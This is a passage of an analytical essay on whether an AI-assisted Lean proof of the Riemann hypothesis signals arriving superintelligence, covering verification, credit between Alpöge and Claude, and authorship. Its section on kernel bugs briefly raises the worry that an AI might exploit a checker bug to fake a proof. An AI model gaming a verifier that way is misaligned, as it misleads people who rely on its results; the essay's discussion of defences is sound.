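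If proving the theorem would not make her a superintelligence, it can't by itself make Claude one. The example is odd, though, because we would expect a person who could prove the hypothesis to be clever in other ways too. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. We can't infer from this that the same holds for AI, which would have to be tested separately.

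Finally, suppose that all the world's mathematicians could think as one mind. Bostrom said that the scientific community is not a superintelligence because it is not an intellect and does many things worse than one person does. "You can't have a real-time conversation" with it, for example. The mathematicians' combined mind would be an intellect and could hold a conversation, but it would still know little about surgery or diplomacy. The 2014 definition of a collective superintelligence, as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires superiority "across many very general domains", and the mathematicians would have it in only one.

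This case also makes the proof look more impressive. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so Alpöge and Claude outdid the whole field on this problem, not just its best member. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the field, because hardly anyone was trying by 2026 and Claude learned its mathematics from what mathematicians had written.

### Whether a general model makes the difference

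Wang can rightly reply that Claude, unlike a chess engine or AlphaFold, is a general model. It also writes software, summarises contracts and discusses medical symptoms, none of which Stockfish can do. The proof shows that a general system, working with an expert, can reason at the highest level in at least one field, which a superhuman chess program could not show. Sceptics who thought language models could only ever be mediocre generalists now have to give up that view.

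The history of these models strengthens the reply, because it suggests that the weak areas critics point to today may be temporary. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. Three years later, mathematics had become the field of the models' most impressive success.

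However, a general design doesn't guarantee good performance on every task. Morris and colleagues made this objection to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues answered that if a model can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is "not yet sufficiently performant". GPT-5, for example, scored full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Language models could write competent essays in 2023 before they were competent at mathematics, so excelling at mathematics in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean they excel at everything else.

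The proof may also show skill rather than intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmark results measure only skill, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts this argument. It doesn't apply here in its simplest form, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the ability to find proofs could be a skill that came from training on many proofs. The objection applies more strongly to Wang than to most people, because he separates intelligence from domain-specific know-how. If the two are separate, some of what Claude displayed may have been know-how about mathematics, which doesn't help in other fields.

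Some invented numbers help locate the disagreement. Suppose that before the proof, someone thought there was a 10% chance that AI was on course to be superhuman at nearly everything within a few years, and a 90% chance that it would be lopsided, meaning superb at mathematics and a few similar fields. If a proof by now was 80% likely on the first view and 20% likely on the second, the 10% should rise to about 31%. If it was 60% likely on the second view, the 10% should rise only to about 13%.

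If AI were lopsided, the proof would not be very surprising, because mathematics is unusually easy for a computer to check. The second calculation therefore seems closer to the truth. Evidence of how the models perform outside mathematics could change this estimate more than another theorem would.

### "Arriving" and "arrived"

It is unclear what would count as the moment superintelligence arrives. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes one picture, from Vernor Vinge's science fiction, in which AI becomes godlike almost immediately after reaching a certain threshold of capability. Smith doubts that the public debate should centre on such an event. If Vinge's picture is right, superintelligence would arrive almost at a single moment, and a good sign of its arrival would be something that happens just before it.

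*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) suggests instead that the beginning might look like six days in November, with the Riemann proof as one of several developments. On this reading, the arrival happens over a period of time. This mostly fits Wang's wording, since he wrote of the beginning of a change and traced it back to December 2024.

On this reading, a single marker is less informative. Suppose there are 100 fields, and superintelligence means surpassing the best humans in 95 of them. AI might do so in the first field in 2026 and in the 95th in 2028 or 2050. A theorem can date the first of these events but gives no information about the last. If AI research is one of the early fields, the rest may follow so quickly that the first and last dates nearly coincide. This is why Wang's argument depends so heavily on recursive self-improvement.

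The period reading also makes the claim harder to refute. If AI in 2035 is still below the best humans in half of all fields, someone could still say that superintelligence is arriving. Wang's title would be a testable forecast only if it included a date or a rate of progress. VentureBeat's claim that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" has a related weakness. VentureBeat doesn't specify which threshold it means, and in the same sentence it denies that humanity has reached the Singularity.

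Williams offers a more careful way to accept the proof as a sign. He thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. He is also broadly sympathetic to sceptics who expect slower self-improvement than proponents of superintelligence do, and a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence. On his account, the proponents can be right about the direction of AI but wrong about its speed and scale. The proof supports them on direction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, responded similarly to that month's events. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November he brought forward a timeline he had held for nearly two decades, but this changed his predicted date without announcing an arrival.

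*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote in 2025, describes the frontier of AI as jagged and says that, because capabilities will not emerge simultaneously, there is "no clear finish line" for AGI. It treats superintelligence as a more useful term, but a standard of "virtually all tasks" has the same problem. The paper recommends watching three specific capabilities instead, none of which is proving theorems: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development.

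## What was proved and how it was checked

Wang's argument depends on the theorem being true. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, as Maier points out, and almost all of them are wrong. Mathematicians normally find the mistakes by reading. Alpöge's archive contains about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean, and reading it at one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would take more than 23 years. The people who accepted the proof in November relied on computers instead, so the strength of this evidence depends on what the computers checked.

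### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) explains that every step in a formal proof goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Someone could check the steps by hand, but there are so many that mathematicians use software. Human referees spent years checking Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

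A person or an AI writes a Lean proof as source code, in fairly large steps. Lean breaks each of these into many small steps and passes them to the kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects them. If a step derives a statement Q from a statement P, the kernel needs a proof of P and a proof that P implies Q, and it checks that P is the same statement in both. The two versions of P may be written differently, as long as they become identical when the kernel fills in definitions and does the arithmetic, as 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 4 do. Otherwise the step fails. The other parts of Lean can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through, because the kernel checks everything they produce.

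A proof that passes Lean's check can still mislead in three ways. The formal statement might not match the conjecture, the author might have hidden an extra assumption, or the kernel might have a bug. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, covered all three in a list of questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. He published it eight days before Alpöge's release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

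Buzzard also lists whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check for a very large proof. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. Alpöge's archive is even larger, but by 21 November dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities.

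### Whether the statement is the right one

Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning. In ordinary notation, it is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement. It would do little harm because nobody could prove it, but a wrong statement that was easy to prove would be more dangerous.

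OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In other cases, the formal statement is hard to judge. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

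The Riemann hypothesis is a much easier case, because its statement in Mathlib, which Sutherland reproduces, takes two lines. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "+ 1" is needed because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which also caused the problem in the Fermat example. With it, the formula gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but every function in Lean has to return a value.

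*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis about 20 months before Alpöge's proof, so the statement was not written to suit the proof. Experts in both Lean and number theory have since vetted the statement.

An author could still keep the wording and change what the words mean, for example by redefining the zeta function somewhere in 175,187 files. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that uses only Mathlib and contains the statements without their proofs. Two independent programs compared the challenge with what Alpöge's archive proves and found an exact match. In the Lean manual, Lean's developers call this kind of comparison the gold standard and recommend it for high-risk cases such as prize competitions and unaligned AI. Sutherland also confirmed that the archive's 8,322 Mathlib files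 were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Mathematicians have long known that the hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of the divisors of every whole number above 5,040. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, and that this result also passed the comparison. This is further evidence that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct, because the proof and the existing code would probably not have fitted together if the statement had been subtly wrong.

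The archive contains proofs of five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four concern the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists often also use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which the archive does not cover. Alpöge expects the method to extend further with more time.

### Hidden assumptions

Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Anyone who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. A less obvious trick would be to declare an obscure inequality that implies the hypothesis and hide it in one of the 175,187 files.

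A single Lean command lists the axioms a theorem depends on. It also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean records a gap as an additional axiom. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran this test along with several others. On 21 November he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules (the separate files of the proof) compile and that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland got the same result.

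The three standard axioms are uncontroversial, and most working mathematicians use all three without mentioning them. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection, even without a rule for picking it.

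### Bugs in the kernel

Concern about the kernel was reasonable in 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), wrote that AI agents had become very effective at finding its weaknesses, and he had to publish two reports on kernel bugs in August alone. Some people worried that an AI might look for a bug to exploit instead of proving a hard theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls this concern theoretical and says he has not yet seen an agent try it without being told to.

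The main protection is to run the same proof through several kernels by different programmers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Five separate programs accepted Alpöge's proof:

| Kernel | Language | Is there a proof that it is reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | C++ | No |
| nanoda | Rust | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Yes |
| con-ron | Rust | Yes, by way of con-leche |

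Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules in Rubinstein's run. He then ran nanoda, which accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) that the five theorems depend on. Sutherland ran con-leche, which accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. That total is slightly lower, probably because nanoda and con-leche count declarations differently.

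Con-leche, which is written in Lean, is the first Lean kernel with a proof of consistency. According to de Moura, everything it accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. If set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement unless the software running it malfunctions. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against that. Nobody can prove that set theory is consistent without assuming something else, but the rest of mathematics depends on the same assumption.

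These checks are not fully independent. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision, so the same family of models helped to produce both the Riemann hypothesis proof and one of its checkers. Lean's own kernel then checked con-leche's consistency proof. Lean4lean closely follows the design of Lean's kernel, so the two could share a mistake. But a false proof would pass only if all five programs had errors that allowed it, including nanoda, which neither Claude nor the Lean team wrote. Maier reports that Sutherland put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero, and the evidence does not seem to support a much higher figure.

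Older copies of con-leche and con-ron couldn't read one type of definition in the proof, and lean4lean exceeded its step limit on five modules until Sutherland raised the limit. According to Maier, some of the slowest runs were still unfinished on the morning of 22 November, including the final stage of one that Buzzard was waiting for. But no program had rejected any part of the proof.

### The shorter proof

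Rubinstein records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and several Anthropic colleagues released a shorter Lean version, again written with Claude, which proves the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than 1/200 of the original. Rubinstein checked it the next day in a five-hour run, and six kernels accepted it. Two are versions of Lean's own kernel, one of which has extra protection against memory errors. Rubinstein could not isolate the run from the rest of the system on his computers, but Sutherland's isolated runs gave the same result.

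The short proof rewrites Alpöge and Claude's argument rather than proving the theorem a different way. It still strengthens the case, because it proves the identical statement without depending on the original proof. The theorem would still be proved if the original 17 million lines contained an error.

The reader who needed 23 years for the original archive could read the compact edition in just over five working weeks. Sernau's team also released an edition of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be readable. The original archive's length is therefore a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty, since much of it came from the way Claude had written the argument down.

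### The idea of the proof

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The easier version concerns equations in a finite system of numbers. For example, take the seven remainders after division by 7 and look for pairs x and y with

y² = x³ + 1

The equation has 11 solutions. The expected number is about 7, one for each value of x, and the theorem guarantees that the actual number differs from 7 by at most 2√7, or about 5.3. For a similar equation with a prime number q of remainders, the limit is 2√q. The Riemann hypothesis similarly keeps the error in the estimated number of primes up to N close to √N.

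Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If its degree is 1,000, it has at most 1,000 roots, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. The limit is lower if each root counts more than once. For example, the root 3 of (x − 3)² counts twice, so it has multiplicity 2. If every solution is a root of multiplicity 10, a polynomial of degree 1,000 allows at most 100 solutions.

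A higher multiplicity requires a polynomial of higher degree. As the multiplicity increases, one part of the error in the final count shrinks and another grows. The two parts balance when the multiplicity is around √q, which is why a square root appears in the result.

To build such a polynomial, Stepanov needed a test for multiplicity, and derivatives provide one. For example, the derivative of (x − 3)² = x² − 6x + 9 is 2x − 6. The polynomial and its derivative both equal zero at x = 3, so 3 is at least a double root. Further derivatives test for higher multiplicities.

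The method has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. A whole number has prime factors in roughly the way a polynomial has roots, and 18 = 2 × 3² contains the factor 3 twice. But every whole number is a constant, so its derivative is 0. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that multiplicity over the integers corresponds to "something like differentiating whole numbers".

The proof uses a chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one set of symmetries into one with another. The sine function repeats when its input shifts by a fixed amount, and automorphic forms are functions with far richer symmetries of this general kind. Each lift in the chain stands in for one more unit of multiplicity.

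The length of the chain depends on how many primes are under study. Number theorists often replace the count of primes with a weighted sum that is easier to handle. Every power of a prime p up to X contributes log p to the sum. For X = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is about 7.8. For large X the sum is close to X, and the hypothesis limits the difference to roughly √X. By Alpöge's account, Claude suggested that the chain should have length √X, so for X = 1,000,000 it would have about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge adds, "what else could it be?" He was probably thinking of Stepanov's argument, where the best multiplicity is also a square root.

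This sketch leaves out nearly all of the work. Maier lists ingredients from across number theory. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of theorems and conjectures that connect number theory with automorphic forms.

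### Rubinstein's guide

Rubinstein has gone furthest in putting the argument into the usual language of number theory. He posted a 164-page working guide on 21 November and a 265-page second version the next day, which was still the latest on 27 November. He wrote the guide with the help of the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it covers only the zeta function, not the other Dirichlet L-functions.

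The guide works backwards from the hypothesis, which Rubinstein first deduces from one main inequality, labelled (M), and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. (M) is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. A zero off the line would add an oscillating term to this sum, making it too large for some values of X and too small for others, so an upper bound alone can be enough to rule out the zero.

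Rubinstein then reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. The guide doesn't prove any of these outright, and it marks which facts he takes from the Lean code. On its own, the guide shows only that the Riemann hypothesis follows if all thirteen are true. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the theorem itself isn't conditional. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which should help specialists divide up the reading.

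### Correctness and understanding

The theorem is proved, and the press reports of 23 November that treated the proof as unsettled were already out of date. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, still called it a "claim" on 4 December, two weeks after Sutherland's first results. Journalists may have been following the sensible practice that used to apply to long proofs, which was to call them claims until experts had read them. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had a gap that took more than a year to repair.

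On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft of Masullo's separate, AI-free proof. About eight hours later, he reported that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Although Masullo's proof was readable, mathematicians could rely only on Alpöge's, which they could not read.

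Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument. Alpöge had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages but chose not to publish it. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well mathematicians had digested them, and put this one last, behind two results about the equations of fluid flow. He expected mathematicians to take some time to digest it, but noted that it at least had a human author who could help.

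Many mathematicians care about understanding a proof at least as much as about whether it is correct. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view in the field that proofs were always a proxy for the real aim, human understanding. Proofs stop being a good proxy if they can be produced without that understanding. Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, wants the profession to give explanations the kind of credit it has given new proofs. A finished version of Rubinstein's guide would be a good candidate for such credit.

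Lean checks only the Lean code, not a prose account of it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations did not match the written proof. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. Anyone who writes one now, including Alpöge, could introduce errors that the Lean code doesn't contain.

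Wang's argument mostly doesn't depend on people understanding the proof. If an AI helps to find a correct proof, it has shown some ability whether or not anyone can follow the result. But mathematicians will need to understand the proof to say what kind of ability it was. It will look like the product of an insight everyone else had missed if it can eventually be shortened to fifty pages around one new idea, and more like the product of great breadth and stamina if it still needs a large part of modern number theory. Wang doesn't distinguish between these talents in his first premise, that the proof is the hardest intellectual feat yet.

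### The Clay prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize depends on understanding as well as correctness. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), whose text dates from 2018, sets four conditions: a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must answer the question in the official description of the problem.

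Alpöge's proof meets the last condition. It doesn't yet meet the first, because Alpöge posted the code on his own website, and a qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, with named editors and expert reviewers. The institute can relax these requirements if experts advise it that a published solution is likely to be correct. That advice would be easy to get here, but the two-year wait would still apply. Alpöge also can't apply for the prize, because the institute doesn't accept direct submissions.

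After the two years, the institute decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration. If it does, a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, examines it and reports back. The institute also considers how far the solution depends on earlier published insights, and may include whoever published them in the award. This could matter here, because Mowshowitz notes that Alpöge's timeline begins with a result in the style of Stepanov that OpenAI announced on 6 October. The rules allow an award to one person or several, and don't mention AI. If the institute can't settle who deserves the credit, it may award nothing.

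In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but described the way from there to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but it stood by their principles and saw value in an unhurried evaluation. Even if a journal published a full account on 1 January 2027, the institute could not begin its own examination until January 2029.

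## How much of the proof was Claude's work

Wang's premise 2, that an AI proved the hypothesis or did the decisive part, depends on who deserves credit for the proof. The Clay institute may one day have to decide the same question. The only detailed evidence comes from Alpöge's four-page note, which he posted four days after finishing the work and before he understood the whole argument.

### Alpöge's account

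Alpöge writes that the argument grew out of a "toy setting". This appears to be the easier analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in finite systems of numbers, which André Weil and Pierre Deligne proved in the 20th century. Alpöge recognised a version of Stepanov's argument without multiplicity (repeated roots) among the results OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's papers of that date were AI-written, so the starting point probably came from a rival company's model, and Alpöge's contribution was to see what it could lead to.

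The note's timeline lists a calculation on 9 October that used a kind of derivative on a special family of curves. For 19 October it lists an equation of the form qN = Mᵏ + R, where Mᵏ is a large main term and R a small remainder. Alpöge says this gave a new proof of Weil and Deligne's theorem that uses only the signs of the terms, and that he then saw the Riemann hypothesis could be proved too, given enough all-nighters. On 20 October the work moved permanently to the weighted count of prime powers. Mowshowitz notes that the final entry, on 16 November, is the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

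Alpöge says he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas from the toy setting. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes his description of the next step: "I guided us to the right situation". After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

| Part of the work | Who did it, by Alpöge's account |
|---|---|
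| Recognising Stepanov's argument in OpenAI's result | Alpöge |
| Combining two ideas from the toy setting | Both, with Alpöge leading |
| Steering to the matching situation for whole numbers | Alpöge |
| The construction that first gave multiplicity 2 | Both, after a search by Alpöge |
| The length of the chain of theta lifts | Claude |
| Technical work on automorphic forms | Mostly Claude |
| The Lean formalization | Both |

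The last row surely understates Claude's share. Even if the formalization took the full six weeks, its 17.4 million lines would average around 400,000 a day, so a person can't have typed more than a tiny part of it.

The length of the chain is harder to judge. Alpöge chose it as the one example that would astonish other mathematicians, but he also thought that, in hindsight, the length could hardly have been anything else. Rubinstein's outline of the proof, as Novaknown describes it, suggests why. The total error from a chain of m lifts grows like m², and it has to stay within a limit. If the limit is roughly x, then m can be at most about √x. A specialist who already had the chain might have found its length this way. It was probably much harder to see that a chain of theta lifts could work at all. Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy setting "led us" to that, so it is unclear who deserves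 the credit. He does say that Claude had tens of other moments like this one.

Alpöge also writes that once they had multiplicity 2, they were going to win. If so, the decisive step came before the part of the work where Claude was furthest ahead. But people often overestimate how inevitable a success was, and the remaining steps involved automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, an area Alpöge admits he had not mastered.

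This admission also limits how much we can learn from his account. He compiled the timeline from Claude's search, and he warns that his summary of the parts where Claude was the expert "might make zero sense". Other specialists have struggled with the note. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one who said that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. The Lean code shows that the argument is correct, but not who thought of each step.

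### Why the division matters to Wang

A mathematician and a model could be superhuman together even if neither is superhuman alone. Suppose Alpöge had a 1% chance of proving the hypothesis in those six weeks without Claude, Claude had a 1% chance without Alpöge, and together they had a 50% chance. Now suppose Claude's chance without Alpöge was 45% and the other two figures were the same. The proof was equally likely in both cases, so its existence is not evidence for one over the other.

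Wang's conclusion that models will be able to automate all of AI research requires something close to the second case. In the first case, Claude would still be extremely useful to AI companies, which employ many experts who could do what Alpöge did. Research might go much faster, but it would still depend on how many of these experts there were and how much time they had. Alpöge says his main contributions were to notice that someone else's result mattered and to choose which analogy to pursue. Good research directors do much the same, so a model that couldn't do this couldn't automate all of AI research.

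AI systems may not need a human partner for long. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), recounts a similar debate over credit in September, after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. It quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. For some years afterward, a strong player with a chess engine could still beat an engine alone. Then the engines improved until the human added almost nothing. If mathematics goes the same way, Alpöge's share of the work matters more for when Wang's premise becomes true than for whether it does.

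### What would separate the cases

Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics that the proof uses and would almost certainly not have finished in six weeks without Claude, so Claude was necessary to this proof.

It is harder to say whether Alpöge was. The closest thing to a test came in the summer, when an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that this person mostly offered encouragement, such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself". According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check the work. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of non-trivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, examined the result only afterwards.

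Alpöge's expertise may explain why Claude succeeded in November after failing in the summer, when the person working with it only offered encouragement. But OpenAI's result of 6 October did not exist in the summer, and Claude might have made good use of it without help. The model may also have been newer. Tao describes it only as "an internal AI model".

The August result is also strong evidence that Claude can supply ideas as well as technique. Claude had almost no guidance, and James Maynard, the Oxford number theorist, said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide, according to TechSpot. The idea did not lead to a proof of the full hypothesis, however. Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no pathway from such approaches to the full hypothesis, and Anthropic did not expect one either.

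Anthropic could run a better test by giving everything published up to 6 October to the model Alpöge used, and having someone with no training in number theory ask it for a proof. If the model succeeded in five runs out of ten, Alpöge's guidance would look helpful but unnecessary. If it failed in all ten, then succeeded when given only the toy setting and the analogy, his guidance would look essential. The test has to use the old model because a newer model's training data may include the published proof.

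Alpöge's record of five major results in about four months, including the Riemann proof, is another kind of evidence. In July he announced an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which had been open since 1939, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. In August he followed it with a result on the six-dimensional sphere, about a question that Heinz Hopf first raised in 1947, according to Quanta Magazine. Tao lists two more, on the equations of fluid flow, which Alpöge and his co-authors released on the same day as the Riemann proof.

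So many successes suggest that Alpöge is unusually good at working with these models, but they might also mean that he had better models than anyone outside the company. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thinks that Alpöge may be more adept than any other individual at getting AI to prove new theorems, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Persiflage's guess, "Surely some of both?", seems right to us. We would learn more by comparing Alpöge with other Anthropic mathematicians who had the same access than by comparing him with outsiders.

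Alpöge was also an expert mathematician before he had any of these models. His curriculum vitae lists a 2020 doctorate from Princeton under the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava, with a thesis on points on curves. Few people could have recognised Stepanov's argument in an unfamiliar form, so a success by a less expert mathematician with the same model would be strong evidence for premise 2.

### The invariant subspace paper

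On 2 December, ten days after Wang's essay, Anthropic released a result in which people seem to have played a much smaller part. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear operators, such as rotations, that move the points of a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The question was whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a setting with lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

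Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the five-page paper is signed by Claude and that its formal version passed machine checking. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits the paper to an internal Claude research model, and that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof independently, and three kernels accepted it.

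This paper is better evidence than the Riemann proof that Claude can find an important argument without an expert's guidance, but it came too late for Wang to cite. A five-page counterexample may also need much less guidance than a proof that draws on most of modern number theory, and the model may not be the one Alpöge used. It would also help to know who chose the problem and how many others the model had failed to solve. The paper makes it more likely that Claude could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, but does not settle the matter.

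The wording of the announcement is another clue to how much of the proof was Claude's work. Anthropic often lists Claude as the author of its mathematical papers, but Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in the first person, as something he had discovered "working with Claude".

### Disagreement over Alpöge's importance

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) gives Alpöge the most credit. He writes that "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts" drove the process and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have managed it alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, as saying that Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus concludes that artificial general intelligence has not arrived, because it would not have needed a human guide. That follows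 if Claude needed a guide, but Marcus wrote before the invariant subspace paper, and his evidence shows that Alpöge guided Claude, not that Claude needed the guidance.

The journalist Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, writes of the same note that Alpöge "gave more credit to the robot". Quanta Magazine is closer to Marcus's position. It says that, unlike other recent AI results, this one "seems to have required" the expertise of the person guiding it. Mowshowitz credits Claude and Alpöge, in that order, in the title of his article and devotes a section to how much Alpöge mattered.

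Persiflage at first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that this made Alpöge sound too passive and added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement." We find this uncertainty more convincing than the confident verdicts, because Persiflage is a specialist in the field and had read the note.

### Authorship

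Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. Soon afterwards, the Fields medalist Tim Gowers pointed to a case that made this difficult. An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points using mathematics developed by people, but nobody had credited the solution to any human, and Gowers thought nobody should.

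OpenAI has since signed its results with the company's name, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. A byline partly reflects company policy, so it is weak evidence of who did the work.

David Holmes, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to mean having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes, being able to answer questions, and having one's ability judged by the work. In the Riemann proof, these are split between Claude and Alpöge. Both contributed ideas, and Claude must have written nearly all the code. Only Alpöge can take responsibility, and he can answer only some of the questions. Wang's premise concerns who had the ideas and, above all, the ability he infers from the result. Someone can sign the declaration, deny that Claude is an author, and still accept that Claude did the hardest part.

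The same distinction applies to the complaint that Alpöge should not have published. Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised Masullo, whose competing proof appeared on the same day. Persiflage disagreed and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. Conrad's objection is about an author's duties. For premise 2, Alpöge's lack of understanding is evidence that the work was Claude's, because he can't have supplied steps he doesn't follow.

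### Anthropic's interest and the timing

Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He released the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, which raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Novaknown. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes the announcement and remarks, "It could have been pre-IPO."

Investors in the offering had already bought their shares, so the news can't have raised the price they paid. Marcus adds that the news came out on the Friday just after the market closed and barely moved the stock in after-hours trading. Anthropic still had much to gain from the publicity, and a story in which Claude outpaces a leading number theorist helps sales more than one in which Claude assists him.

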